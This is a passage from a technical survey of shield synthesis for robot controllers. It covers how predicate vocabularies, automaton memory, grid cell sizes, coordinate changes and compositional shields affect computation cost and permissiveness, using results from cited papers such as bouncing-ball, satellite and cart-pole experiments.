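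A robot's planner may spend more time on grounding, in which it fills the slots of each action with particular objects, than on processing automata. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) adds temporal rules to a planner that chooses both a robot's actions and its movements. The method turns each rule into its own automaton, with formulas on the transitions, and builds these formulas into the descriptions of the robot's actions. In three robotics environments, each extra rule added roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds to this step, while grounding took up most of the total time.

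The size of the planning problem depended heavily on how the rules were encoded. Zaman and Neary's method lets the planner consider an action that breaks a rule, but the action deletes a marker that the plan needs to succeed. When they instead wrote each rule into the conditions for taking an action, the planner made a separate copy of the action for every combination of ways to satisfy the rules. The number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of rules. In one environment, this version ran out of its three gigabytes of memory at 15 rules, before planning began.

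### Predicates that depend on one another

A set of n propositions can produce up to 2^n letters, but predicates about the same quantity often rule out many of the combinations. If a robot is within one metre of a person, it is also within two. An engineer who adds ten distance thresholds gets eleven possible letters instead of 1,024, because the letter depends only on how many thresholds the distance falls below. A finer scale for one quantity therefore adds far fewer letters than the same number of unrelated propositions.

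A program that treats the propositions as independent will consider combinations that are physically impossible, and this can make a shield fail. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a car engine, where a controller has to keep the air-fuel ratio close to a target. In power mode, the relative error must stay below 0.2. After a switch from power mode to normal mode, it must stay below 0.02 until power mode returns. An error below 0.02 is also below 0.2, so no physical state makes the stricter proposition true and the looser one false.

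Suppose the engine has just switched to normal mode and the error is 0.3, so "error below 0.2" and "error below 0.02" are both false. The rule now requires "error below 0.02". An ordinary shield changes as few truth values as possible, which normally keeps it unobtrusive, so it makes that proposition true and leaves "error below 0.2" false. The resulting command is impossible because the error would have to be both less than 0.02 and at least 0.2.

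Checking the predicates in pairs can miss such conflicts. Wu and colleagues also consider the predicates x + y ≤ 1.53, x < 1 and y < 1. The first can be true when either of the others is false, but not when both are, because x + y would then be at least 2.

Their solution adds two automata to the shield's game. The feasibility automaton checks the shield's output and enters an "infeasible" state when the shield picks a combination of truth values that no real numbers satisfy. The shield must avoid this state as well as avoid breaking the rule. The relaxation automaton checks the shield's input from the rest of the system. It enters an "impossible" state on a combination that can't occur, such as an error below 0.02 that isn't below 0.2, or on a sequence that would need time to run backwards. The game counts "impossible" states as safe because the shield doesn't have to respond to inputs that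 can't occur.

The program finds the conflicts with a solver for linear constraints. It first separates predicates that don't affect one another. When it finds an impossible combination, it looks for the smallest part that is impossible on its own, which rules out every combination containing that part.

Wu and colleagues built shields for thirteen sets of rules, covering engines, cars, drones, insulin doses and a water tank. Each shield took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds to build. Two of the sets show that the number of states can rise without new predicates. One driving rule required a car to keep a steady speed when no collision threatened. Its automaton had 6 states, and the shield had 19. They then added a rule that the car must stop for at least two seconds when a collision threatened. The number of predicates stayed at eight, but the automaton grew to 14 states and the shield to 164.

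### Rules about numbers that the robot chooses

In the engine example, a fixed list of impossible combinations was enough. Sometimes the list depends on a number that the environment chooses. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, deal with this case. At each step of their running example, the environment picks a number x and the system then picks a number y. The rule has two parts:

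- if x < 2, then y > 1 at the next step;
- if x ≥ 2, then y < x at the same step.

Replacing x < 2, y > 1 and y < x with three separate propositions can make an unachievable rule look achievable. If the system can set the last two freely, it can satisfy the rule by making both true every time. But if x and y must be whole numbers, the environment can choose x = 0 and then x = 2, after which y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible. If fractions are allowed, y = 1.5 always works. The three propositions are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine whether the rule is achievable.

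Rodríguez and Sánchez add a formula that records the missing information. For each kind of move by the environment, it lists the combinations of truth values that the system can bring about. For example, when x is 2 and the numbers are whole, the system can make y > 1 true or y < x true, but not both. They prove that the system can satisfy the original rule exactly when it can satisfy the version with propositions and the added formula. Ordinary synthesis tools can then solve that version. The proof covers any arithmetic in which a solver can always answer the necessary questions, including linear arithmetic on whole numbers.

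The extra formula is expensive to compute. With n literals, meaning n basic comparisons such as y > 1, there are 2^n combinations of truth values. Any set of these combinations might be the one that some move leaves open to the system, so there are 2^(2^n) sets to consider. The simplest algorithm asks the solver about each of them. A faster one uses every answer to exclude many other sets. The researchers timed both on an artificial example with two variables:

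| Literals | Sets to consider | Simple algorithm | Faster algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 256 | 3.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,842 s | 17 s |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | no result | 69 s |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^19 | no result | 402 s |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | no result | 3,596 s |

The number of literals doesn't by itself determine how long it takes to work out the dependencies between predicates. In a specification for a lift, seven literals about a single variable took only 32 seconds. The largest group, twelve literals about four variables in a specification for a train, took 6,571 seconds, or almost two hours. Literals that share no variables can go into separate groups, so the time depends on the largest group and not on the whole vocabulary. Once the extra formula was ready, an ordinary tool decided each case in less than seven seconds, so in the hard cases working out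 the dependencies took far longer than solving the game.

An engineer can save time by computing only part of the extra formula, but the shield then interferes more. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) show why with a similar rule over whole numbers: if x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step, and if x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at the same step. When x is 9, no y can be both greater than x and at most 9, but when x is smaller, such a y exists. Among values below 10, a clever opponent would always prefer 9, because it leaves the system fewer options. A program can therefore treat every x below 10 as 9 when deciding whether the system can win.

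The real environment doesn't always act like a worst-case opponent. Suppose x is 0 at the first step and the controller proposes y = 2, which breaks no rule. The smaller formula doesn't include the option "y greater than x and at most 9", so the shield overrides the proposal, perhaps with −1. The shield remains safe but blocks harmless actions, much like one with coarse cells. Here, though, the engineer can make the shield allow those actions by computing the complete formula, without changing the rule or its predicates.

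Rodríguez and colleagues also built shields for the thirteen sets of rules from 2019. On average, the new shields took 0.21 microseconds to choose truth values and 0.157 milliseconds to produce a number, compared with 0.47 microseconds and 0.557 milliseconds for the old ones. The times for the old shields match those in the 2019 paper, so newer hardware may explain part of the difference. Both are fast enough for most robots. A solver that runs during operation may still be a risk, because it might not finish or might give different answers to the same problem. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, avoid this risk by computing in advance a function that supplies the number.

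The 2023 method can't handle a predicate that compares values from different moments, such as "the tea is cooler than it was a minute ago". *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses rules with such predicates.

### Memory in place of a proposition

An automaton's state can sometimes record a fact that the engineer would otherwise have to include as a proposition. In Wu and colleagues' engine, the letter for normal mode is the same whether or not the engine has ever been in power mode, but the strict limit on the error applies only if it has. The state records the switch out of power mode, so the vocabulary doesn't need a proposition such as has_left_power_mode.

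The engineer has the same choice with the cup robot. If the cup had a thermometer, the engineer could use the vocabulary {is_hot, near_person, lidded} and require the lid whenever the first two were true. This rule needs no memory, its automaton has two states, and the product has at most 400 × 8 × 2 = 6,400 states. Without a thermometer, a switch on the kettle could detect that somebody filled the cup with something hot, and the automaton can remember it. filled_hot and the state "hot" were added for this purpose, and they raised the limit to 19,200 states.

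The robot still has to find out when the tea has cooled. Suppose the engineer drops the proposition cooled as well and has the automaton count twenty minutes from the last filling. At one step per second, the single state "hot" becomes 1,200 states, one for each second remaining. The vocabulary shrinks to three propositions, but the limit on the product rises to 400 × 8 × 1,202 = 3,846,400. An external timer that sets cooled to true would avoid the extra states. Memory is a good substitute for a proposition when the automaton has to remember a yes-or-no fact, but not when it has to remember a number.

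Some tools represent automaton states as propositions. Zaman and Neary's planner has no separate place to keep an automaton's state, so they add a proposition for each state to the planner's description of the world. Only one of these propositions is true at a time, so three of them multiply the number of situations by at most three, rather than the eight possible with three independent propositions.

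The two designs also fail differently. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading for a second makes is_hot wrong only for that second, but if the kettle's switch fails to register a filling, the automaton stays in "not hot" for as long as the tea can scald, unless somebody refills the cup. The same happens if a guest pours the tea from a flask, or if the monitor restarts halfway through a trip and returns to its usual starting state, "not hot". Starting in "hot" after a restart would be safer, but the robot would then have to keep a lid on every cup near people, even an empty one, until cooled became true.

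## Synthesis experiments on cell size and choice of variables

Splitting cells never makes a shield stricter if the algorithm computes every move exactly, but an engineer can't tell from this result how small the cells must be to give a useful shield, or how long the computation will then take. Experiments can measure both for particular systems. Some vary the number of cells, and others change the quantities that the grid divides, for instance from height to energy. Changing the quantities has reduced the computation most.

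### How the experiments compute a shield

A user of *Uppaal Coshy* lists the variables that matter, with a lower bound, an upper bound and a number of divisions for each. The tool then works in three stages:

1. It places n evenly spaced sample points along each dimension of every cell, so a cell in a grid of k variables has n^k points. A cell counts as safe at first only if all its points satisfy the rule.
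2. It simulates each action from each point until the controller has its next choice, and records the cell where the simulation ends. If outcomes are partly random, it repeats each simulation m times.
3. It solves the safety game on the recorded moves.

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues measured how often the second stage misses moves with the bouncing ball. They drew 100 million random states, simulated one step from each, and checked whether the recorded moves included the one that occurred. With three sample points per dimension and cells no wider than one unit, the recorded moves included it more than 99% of the time. A missed move does no harm unless it leads out of the safe region.

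Sampling is much faster than the safe alternative, which is to over-approximate the moves with JuliaReach. On a grid of 3.6 million cells, sampling four points per dimension took 19 minutes, while JuliaReach took 41 hours. The difference could be larger for most robots, because the ball's motion between bounces is linear, which favours JuliaReach.

### Grids too coarse to give any shield

The same 2023 experiments computed shields on several grids for three other systems. In cruise control, a car must follow another without hitting it. An oil pump must keep the volume in a tank between two limits, and a voltage converter must hold its output within 0.5 volts of 15.

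| System | Cells | Sample points per dimension | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | Starting state unsafe |
| Cruise control | 1.5 million | 2 | 13 min 16 s | No violation in tests |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | Starting state unsafe |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 2 | 32 min 15 s | No violation in tests |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | No violation in tests |
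| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | Starting state unsafe |
| Voltage converter | 1.7 million | 3 | 8 min 59 s | No violation in tests |

For cruise control and the oil pump, synthesis gave no usable shield until the cells were made half as wide, and the resulting shields passed every test. Halving the width multiplies the number of cells by four for two variables, by eight for three and by 128 for seven.

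The converter experiments show that passing tests isn't enough to establish that a shield is safe. On the coarsest grid, two sample points per dimension gave a shield within 41 seconds, and no test run exposed a failure. With three or four points, the algorithm found no safe strategy from the starting state. The extra points must have revealed moves that the first computation missed, so the shield exists only because its model is incomplete.

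*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) gives a way to bound how much a finer grid could add to an existing shield, for systems in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one, such as a water tank. The method computes one safe region from a cautious abstraction and another from an optimistic one. The true safe region lies between them, so the gap limits what further splitting could gain. In the paper's example, a grid of 280 by 60 cells was enough for the cautious region to fill almost all of the true one.

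### Coordinates that follow the motion

The point that circles a disc-shaped obstacle, from the 2024 work of Brorholt and colleagues, has few enough cells to work through by hand. At each step the point turns clockwise by 1.2 radians about the centre, which moves it from (x, y) to approximately

(0.36x + 0.93y, −0.93x + 0.36y).

The square runs from −2 to 2 in both directions, and the grid has sixteen cells of width 1. Suppose the disc touches only the four central cells, so only these are unsafe at the start.

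In the first round, the algorithm marks as unsafe the whole outer cell with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. It does so because the cell contains the point (1, 0), which moves to (0.36, −0.93), inside a central cell. Each of the other seven cells that share a side with the central block contains a similar point.

Only the four corner cells remain. The top right one contains (1, 1), which moves to (1.29, −0.57), inside a cell that the algorithm has just marked. The other three corners fail in the same way, so no safe cell is left after two rounds. Yet the point that starts at (1, 1) stays 1.41 units from the centre and never touches the disc.

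Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by replacing x and y with the angle θ and the distance r = √(x² + y²). The simulator still uses x and y, so the algorithm converts each sample point back to x and y, simulates one step, and converts the result to θ and r. A finer square grid might also have worked, but it would have required more computation.

Their satellite model adds steering and more obstacles. At each step the satellite can continue ahead or change its distance from the centre by 1% in either direction. It must avoid several discs and stay within two units of the centre. Computing the shield took 2 minutes 41 seconds on 176,400 square cells, but only 10 seconds on 27,300 cells in θ and r. The square grid was also less accurate despite having more cells, and ruled out a wide area around the central obstacle where the satellite could safely have continued ahead.

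The new grid reduces the number of cells only about sixfold, probably because the other obstacles aren't at the centre. Behind each one is a narrow tail of states from which the satellite can no longer continue ahead, and the grid still needs fairly small cells to capture these tails.

The satellite's task was to visit as many target areas as possible, so the researchers could also measure how much overcaution lowers the score. A controller trained without a shield scored 1.12. It scored 0.79 under the shield from the square grid and 1.50 under the shield from the polar grid. Training the controller itself in the new coordinates did not help in the same way, and the satellite's best score came from a controller that learned in x and y under the polar shield.

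### Energy in place of height

In the bouncing-ball model, a player can try to hit the ball every tenth of a second and must keep it from ever coming to rest. A hit works only if the ball is at least four metres up, and each bounce removes a random 3% to 15% of its speed.

*Uppaal Coshy* first divides velocity, from −13 to 13 metres per second, into 1,300 intervals of 0.02 metres per second, and height, from 0 to 11 metres, into 550 intervals of two centimetres. It also tracks whether the ball is in the air or has stopped, which doubles the total to 1,430,000 cells. With three sample points per dimension, the computation took 218 seconds. Coarser grids on these variables permit less, or nothing.

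The developers then trained controllers to hit the ball as rarely as possible. Without the shield, the controller learned never to hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 two-minute test runs. With the shield, it hit the ball about 35 times per run, and the ball never came to rest.

The second grid replaces height p with mechanical energy, which for a ball of one kilogram is

e = 9.81p + ½v².

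A ball at rest seven metres up has an energy of 68.7 joules. When it has fallen to four metres, it is moving at 7.7 metres per second and its energy is still 68.7 joules. Energy changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it, so it has the same role as the distance from the centre in the circling example. In free flight, the ball moves along one row of the grid, and its velocity changes by about one metre per second at each step.

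Dividing energy into 25 intervals and velocity into 26, then doubling the count as before, gives 1,300 cells. *Uppaal Coshy* computed this shield in 5 seconds, about 44 times faster than with the earlier grid, which had 1,100 times as many cells. Each cell is now one metre per second wide and covers four joules, or about 41 centimetres of height at a given speed.

The 2024 paper, which introduced this transformation, reports an even larger reduction in time, from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. However, it says the original grid had 520,000 cells, while the 2023 paper gives 19 minutes as the time for 3.6 million cells. The figures from *Uppaal Coshy* are a safer comparison because the same tool produced both. Neither comparison holds permissiveness exactly constant. In 2024 the researchers chose the grid sizes by eye to make plots of the two shields look alike, and neither shield was strictly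 more permissive than the other.

Energy alone can't show whether the ball is above four metres, where a hit works, so the shield needs a second variable. Velocity is a better choice than height. With energy and height, the algorithm marked every cell unsafe, because they determine the ball's speed but not its direction. At four metres and 68.7 joules, the ball may be rising or falling at 7.7 metres per second. If it is rising, a hit sends it down at about 11 metres per second. If it is falling, it is already too fast for a hit to affect it. The shield has to allow for both outcomes in the same cell.

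An engineer could look for a similar quantity for the cup-carrying robot. If the robot approaches a person at speed v and can brake at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The distance to the person minus this stopping distance stays constant while the robot brakes fully. A grid on that margin might therefore need far fewer cells than one on distance and speed, but the engineer would still have to test whether a second variable is needed.

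### Merging cells after the computation

Neighbouring cells in a finished shield often permit the same actions. *Uppaal Coshy* includes an algorithm, CAAP, that merges such cells into larger rectangular regions. It starts from a single cell and extends the region in one direction at a time. It makes an extension only if all the cells inside permit the same actions, the new region doesn't overlap a finished one, and whatever remains of any region it cuts into is still a rectangle. When it can't extend the region in any direction, it starts again elsewhere. The result may not be the smallest possible set of regions, but the merged shield permits exactly the same actions as the original.

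The developers also tested three other models. The first is a boost converter that has to keep its voltage and current within limits. The second is a random walk in which a player has to cover a distance before time runs out, choosing between fast, expensive steps and slow, cheap ones. The third is a water tank with a pump that the controller switches on and off while the outflow varies periodically.

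| Model | Cells | Time to compute | Regions after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, height and velocity | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Bouncing ball, energy and velocity | 1,300 | 5 s | 79 | not reported |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The converter had a tenth as many cells as the first bouncing ball but took more than six times as long to compute. Its outcomes vary so much that the tool ran 20 simulations of each action from each sample point, compared with one for the ball. Computing time therefore depends on the number of simulations as well as the number of cells.

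Merging makes a shield small enough for a robot's onboard computer, but it can't shorten the main computation, because the algorithm must determine which actions each cell permits before it can merge any. The ball's finished shield fits into 2,972 regions, yet the tool needed a much finer grid to find it. At every step of the game, the algorithm rounds the set of reachable states up to whole cells, and the rounding errors accumulate over a long run. Using the finished shield only requires looking up one state at a time, so large regions no longer cause any error. Changing the variables reduces the rounding errors during the game, which saves both time and storage.

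### Splitting cells only where a proof fails

Another way to use fewer cells is to start with a coarse grid and split only the cells that cause problems. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) tested this with fixed controllers in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They took the cells from which a system actually succeeds and measured how many of them an abstraction could verify. When the check failed, their program looked for a spurious counterexample and split cells until that counterexample disappeared.

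One system was a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Splitting cells increased the grid from 400 cells to about 6,500 and the verified share from 8% to 42–43%. This took 77 to 149 minutes, depending on which of two methods the program used to estimate the moves. With the same two methods, a uniform grid of 10,000 cells had a verified share of 84–89% and took less than three seconds to build.

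The result may be less discouraging for safety rules. The car has to reach the top eventually, so an abstract path that stays in one cell forever counts as a failure, even if the real car would soon leave that cell. Such paths may have produced many of the counterexamples that the program spent its time removing. They would not violate a rule that only forbids dangerous states, as long as the cell is safe.

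### A transformation found without knowing the physics

For the circling point and the ball, the researchers already knew a quantity that stays constant. They knew of none for their third case study, a cart that must keep a pole within 0.21 radians (12 degrees) of upright by pushing left or right every fiftieth of a second. The pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position, so the shield needs only the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω.

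On these variables, a grid of 30 by 30 cells gave a shield, but on a grid of 20 by 20 every cell ended up unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues used the failed grid to find a better variable:

1. They stopped the computation on the 20-by-20 grid after three rounds, before the unsafe region had spread everywhere. The result guarantees safety for only three steps, but its boundaries roughly match those of the true shield.
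2. At each angle they took the midpoint between the upper and lower boundaries, and fitted a curve through these midpoints: p(θ) = −141.7θ³ − 4.55θ.
3. They replaced ω with ω − p(θ), the pole's distance from this curve.

The curve has a physical meaning, although nobody supplied it in advance. At an angle of 0.1 radians, p is about −0.6, so a pole leaning that far is midway between the boundaries when it swings back towards upright at 0.6 radians per second. The boundaries are nearly flat in the new variables, so they fit a rectangular grid much better.

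With the new variable, 20 by 20 cells were enough. The failed attempt had used the same number of cells, so the change of variable made the difference. It saved little time in practice, because both successful shields took about half a second or less. The method also requires boundaries simple enough to fit with a curve after a few rounds, and the researchers had not yet turned it into a general procedure.

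### Systems with more variables

Most of these successes involve two or three variables. Peper and colleagues also tested a unicycle that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, which takes two variables for position and one for heading. With a grid of 216,000 cells, they verified only 22% to 27% of the cells from which the unicycle actually succeeded. Removing loops that the unicycle would soon leave raised the share to 63% with sampled moves, but left it at about 20% with the most cautious method of estimating moves.

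Dividing seven variables into millions of cells may still give no useful guarantee. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which presents the results of a competition between verification tools, includes a building whose controller has to keep one room within half a degree of 20 °C for six time steps. One tool divided all seven variables into 4.9 million cells. After 6,396 seconds of synthesis, the success probability it could guarantee was below one in ten billion. Another tool, SySCoRe, first reduced the model to two variables and then used 9 million cells. It finished in 71 seconds and guaranteed a success probability of roughly 0.95 to 0.97.

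The two results aren't strictly comparable because, according to the report, implementations disagree about the exact model. Still, the rule concerns only one room's temperature, so a good two-variable summary can preserve most of the relevant information. The first tool had to spread its cells over all seven variables, which left only eight divisions for most of them.

A seven-variable vehicle in the same report failed for the simpler reason that no cell in its grid lay entirely inside the target region, so the guaranteed probability of reaching the target was zero. The grid had 157,500 cells, and the computation took more than a day. The engineers could have found the problem beforehand by comparing the cell boundaries with the target region.

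More recent work doesn't need a complete model, but it is still limited in how many variables it can handle. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues compute a shield from recorded moves of a simulated car on a hill, using a grid of 200 positions by 30 velocities. With one learning algorithm, the shield raised the number of training runs without unsafe steps from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With a second algorithm, the shield improved safety by the same amount, but the number of runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, perhaps because the car needs momentum that the shield sometimes forbids. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest uneven grids, with small cells near the boundary of the safe region, as one way to handle more variables.

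### Tests in simulation

All these shields controlled simulated systems, and most of the evidence for the sampled ones is statistical. For the bouncing ball, 10,000 runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that the ball comes to rest in fewer than about one run in 1,900. A robot with the same limit on its failure rate could fail about every 19 days if it made 100 trips a day. More runs without a failure would lower the limit, but any error in the simulator would affect those runs too.

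The experiments also start from a hazard already in the model. The ball's model includes only vertical motion, so no grid on its variables, however fine, could show whether the ball is about to break a window.

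## Experiments on splitting a vocabulary into parts and layers

When a single product automaton would be too large, an engineer can use composition or hierarchy instead. Composition gives each rule, or each part of the robot's surroundings, its own small automaton or shield and combines their outputs. Hierarchy describes most situations coarsely and uses finer cells or propositions only where the robot needs them. Composition works well for monitors, but it can leave a shielded robot with no permitted action.

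### Ten monitors side by side

Suppose a robot carries ten cups, and each cup has its own copy of the three-state automaton. A program that runs the ten copies side by side stores 30 states and looks up ten transitions per step. An explicit product has one state for every combination, or 3^10 = 59,049 states. Merging all the combinations that contain "violated" leaves the 1,025 states mentioned earlier, about 34 times as many as the separate copies need.

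The separate monitors miss no violation. The joint rule requires all ten cup rules to hold, so the robot breaks it exactly when it breaks at least one of them. Each automaton reads the same letters as it would inside the product, so it enters "violated" at the same step. The separate monitors also show which cup's rule the robot broke.

A joint automaton can sometimes reject earlier than separate monitors. Suppose one rule requires the robot to be in the kitchen at the next step, and another requires it to be somewhere else. No continuation satisfies both, so the smallest automaton for the pair rejects immediately, while the separate monitors reject one step later. That delay matters for a shield, which has to act before the violation happens, but hardly matters in a record of violations.

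### Two shields with no action in common

Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with an open cup of hot tea, and the lid is on the counter. A door leads into a short passage and locks behind the robot. The passage leads to the living room, where somebody is sitting just inside. The robot has two rules, each with its own shield:

- The robot never spends two steps in a row in the passage, because it is a fire exit.
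- An open cup of hot tea never comes near a person.

| Robot's position | Passage shield allows | Tea shield allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, lid off | stay, enter passage | stay, enter passage | stay, enter passage |
| Passage, lid off | go on | wait | nothing |
| Passage, lid on | go on | wait, go on | go on |

Each shield is correct for its own rule. The passage shield lets the robot leave the kitchen because the robot can go straight on to the living room. The tea shield lets it leave because it can wait in the passage. Once the robot is in the passage with an open cup, no action satisfies both rules, including doing nothing, which counts as waiting.

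A shield computed for both rules together avoids this. It marks being in the passage with the lid off as unsafe, since every action there leads to a violation, and blocks the robot from entering until the lid is on.

Such a deadlock can't occur if the shields control separate things. If one shield restricts only a robot's left arm and another only its right, and neither arm affects the other, any permitted command for the left arm can be combined with any permitted command for the right. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, make a similar distinction for teams of robots. Each robot's own state is enough to check that it avoids obstacles and stays within its speed limit, but checking that robots don't collide or that the whole team stays in radio contact requires their joint state. Even a rule about one robot may not be separable if other robots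 influence its motion, as when two robots carry the same table.

### Combining shields while the robot moves

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, combine separate shields and then remove the deadlocks. Their method is for robots that discover hazards as they go, so the engineer knows which hazards are possible but not which ones the robot will meet. It has three steps:

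1. Before the robot starts, a program computes the most permissive shield for each possible hazard on its own. These are the atomic safety controllers.
2. When the robot's sensors reveal which hazards are present, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant controllers allow.
3. It removes every cell that has no action left, then every action that could lead to a removed cell, and repeats this until nothing changes.

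In the kitchen example, the third step removes the passage with the lid off and then the action of entering it.

Corsi and colleagues prove that the resulting shield permits exactly what a shield computed from scratch for the combined rule would permit on the same abstraction. Any controller that satisfies both rules and never runs out of actions also satisfies each rule separately. The most permissive controller for each rule therefore contains all of that controller's actions, and so does the intersection. The argument depends on each safety rule having a single most permissive controller, which a rule like "the robot eventually delivers the cup" generally lacks.

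The test used a simulated vehicle that detects obstacles only within a square around itself. The coarsest grid divides this square into 400 positions, any of which may contain an obstacle, so the vocabulary has 400 propositions of the form "position k is occupied". Preparing a separate shield for every arrangement of obstacles would mean solving 2^400 problems, but the new method prepares only 400 controllers. Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest, including the time to build the abstraction.

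While the vehicle moved, combining the controllers averaged between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Recomputing the whole shield took up to five times as long, with the largest difference on the finest grid. The vehicle never hit an obstacle, as the proof guarantees. However, one step of the model lasts only a tenth of a second, so a physical robot would often have moved before its new shield was ready.

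The way the vehicle switches shields could cover part of this delay. Each shield treats everything outside the visible square as unsafe, so it never lets the vehicle leave the area it has checked. The vehicle keeps its old shield until the new one has a safe action for its current state. By another theorem, the vehicle therefore always has a safe action, but only if the obstacles stand still. A person who walks into the square can make the old shield wrong. A safe action also may not bring the vehicle closer to its goal, and the vehicle got stuck in some simulations.

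### Sub-shields for a robot that doesn't know where it is

Splitting can save even more when the robot can't observe its exact state. The shield then has to track the belief support, which is the set of states the robot might be in. A model with n states has 2^n − 1 possible belief supports, so each extra state can double the number. Dividing the states into smaller groups reduces the exponent.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a map into quadrants and computes a sub-shield for each. In one of its problems, Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with traps. The robot doesn't know where it started, each move may take it one square or two, and it can tell only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. The model of each quadrant also includes the squares just outside that the robot can reach in one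 move, and treats a run as over when the robot reaches one of them. During operation, each sub-shield receives the part of the belief support that lies in its own quadrant, and the robot may take only actions that all the sub-shields allow.

In the other problems below, the robot has to escape from a faster robot (Evade) or catch another robot before it leaves the grid (Intercept). For these problems, Carr and colleagues used sixteen parts, one for each pair of quadrants the two robots might occupy.

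| Problem | States, whole model | Time for one shield | States, individual part | Total time for sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

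Splitting solved some problems that a single shield could not solve within the time limit of 100,000 seconds, or almost 28 hours. The paper describes the gain in size as two orders of magnitude, but its state counts don't support this. The largest model solved with a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest solved with sub-shields has 49,235, about five times as many. The paper gives no state count for one larger Evade problem, because the program timed out before building the whole model.

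In these tests, learning robots committed no violations with either sub-shields or a single shield. Without a shield, they averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards. Splitting the shield slowed learning. During training, 75% of runs with sub-shields succeeded, compared with 90% of runs with a single shield. After training, the success rate was 95% for both.

The safety theorem in the paper shows that no permitted action leads to an unsafe state, but not that some action is always permitted. Suppose the robot might be on either side of a border between two quadrants, and only a move to the left is safe on one side and only a move to the right on the other. The two sub-shields then have no permitted action in common. A single shield for the whole map would have kept the robot from becoming this uncertain about its position.

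The border can cause a similar problem. Each quadrant's model ends just outside the quadrant, so a sub-shield that only has to avoid traps could let the robot cross into a square with no safe way out. When the robot also has a goal to reach, Carr and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring each sub-shield to handle arrivals from neighbouring quadrants as starting positions. Corsi and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that everything beyond the border is unsafe. This restricts the robot more but guarantees it a next action.

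Carr and colleagues chose all their splits by hand. They suggest that a program could look for groups of states with few transitions between them, but leave this for future work.

### Building one automaton from many

If a shield needs the joint automaton after all, the order of construction can keep it from becoming unnecessarily large. A program could first form all 59,049 combinations for the ten cups and then reduce them to 1,025. Alternatively, it can combine the two smallest automata, minimise the result, and repeat:

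- Two cups give 3 × 3 = 9 states, which minimise to 5. Doing this for every pair leaves five automata with 5 states each.
- Combining four of these in pairs gives 25 states each time, which minimise to 17. One 5-state automaton is left over.
- Combining that one with a 17-state automaton gives 85 states, which minimise to 65.
- The last step gives 17 × 65 = 1,105 states, which minimise to 1,025.

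The program never has to handle an automaton much larger than the final one.

*Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents Lisa, a translator that uses this procedure. Lisa splits a long formula wherever "and" joins two requirements, translates each part separately, and combines the smallest automata first. It switches to a symbolic representation and stops minimising when the automata become too large, which for most formulas means that both automata in the next pair have more than 800 states or their product could have more than 2,500. Minimising usually removes half to two thirds of the states, which is worthwhile in a table but saves only one or two bits in a symbolic representation.

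With limits of one hour and eight gigabytes of memory, Lisa translated 372 of 454 test formulas, compared with 307 for a method based on MONA, the tool that had limited Syft in 2017. Among formulas whose smallest automaton had at least 100,000 states, Lisa translated 26 and the MONA method translated 8. MONA was still the fastest for automata with fewer than 50,000 states. Lisa's advantage may differ for an actual robot's rules, because 400 of the test formulas were random combinations of smaller ones.

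The tests also included a program that keeps the parts separate until it solves the game. Its automata take little computation to build, but without minimisation their combination has many more states, which makes the game harder to solve. Lisa doesn't entirely remove this difficulty. On one family of problems, whose formulas describe binary counters, the synthesis tool built on Lisa could spend more than 90% of its time on the game.

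### Coarse cells by default

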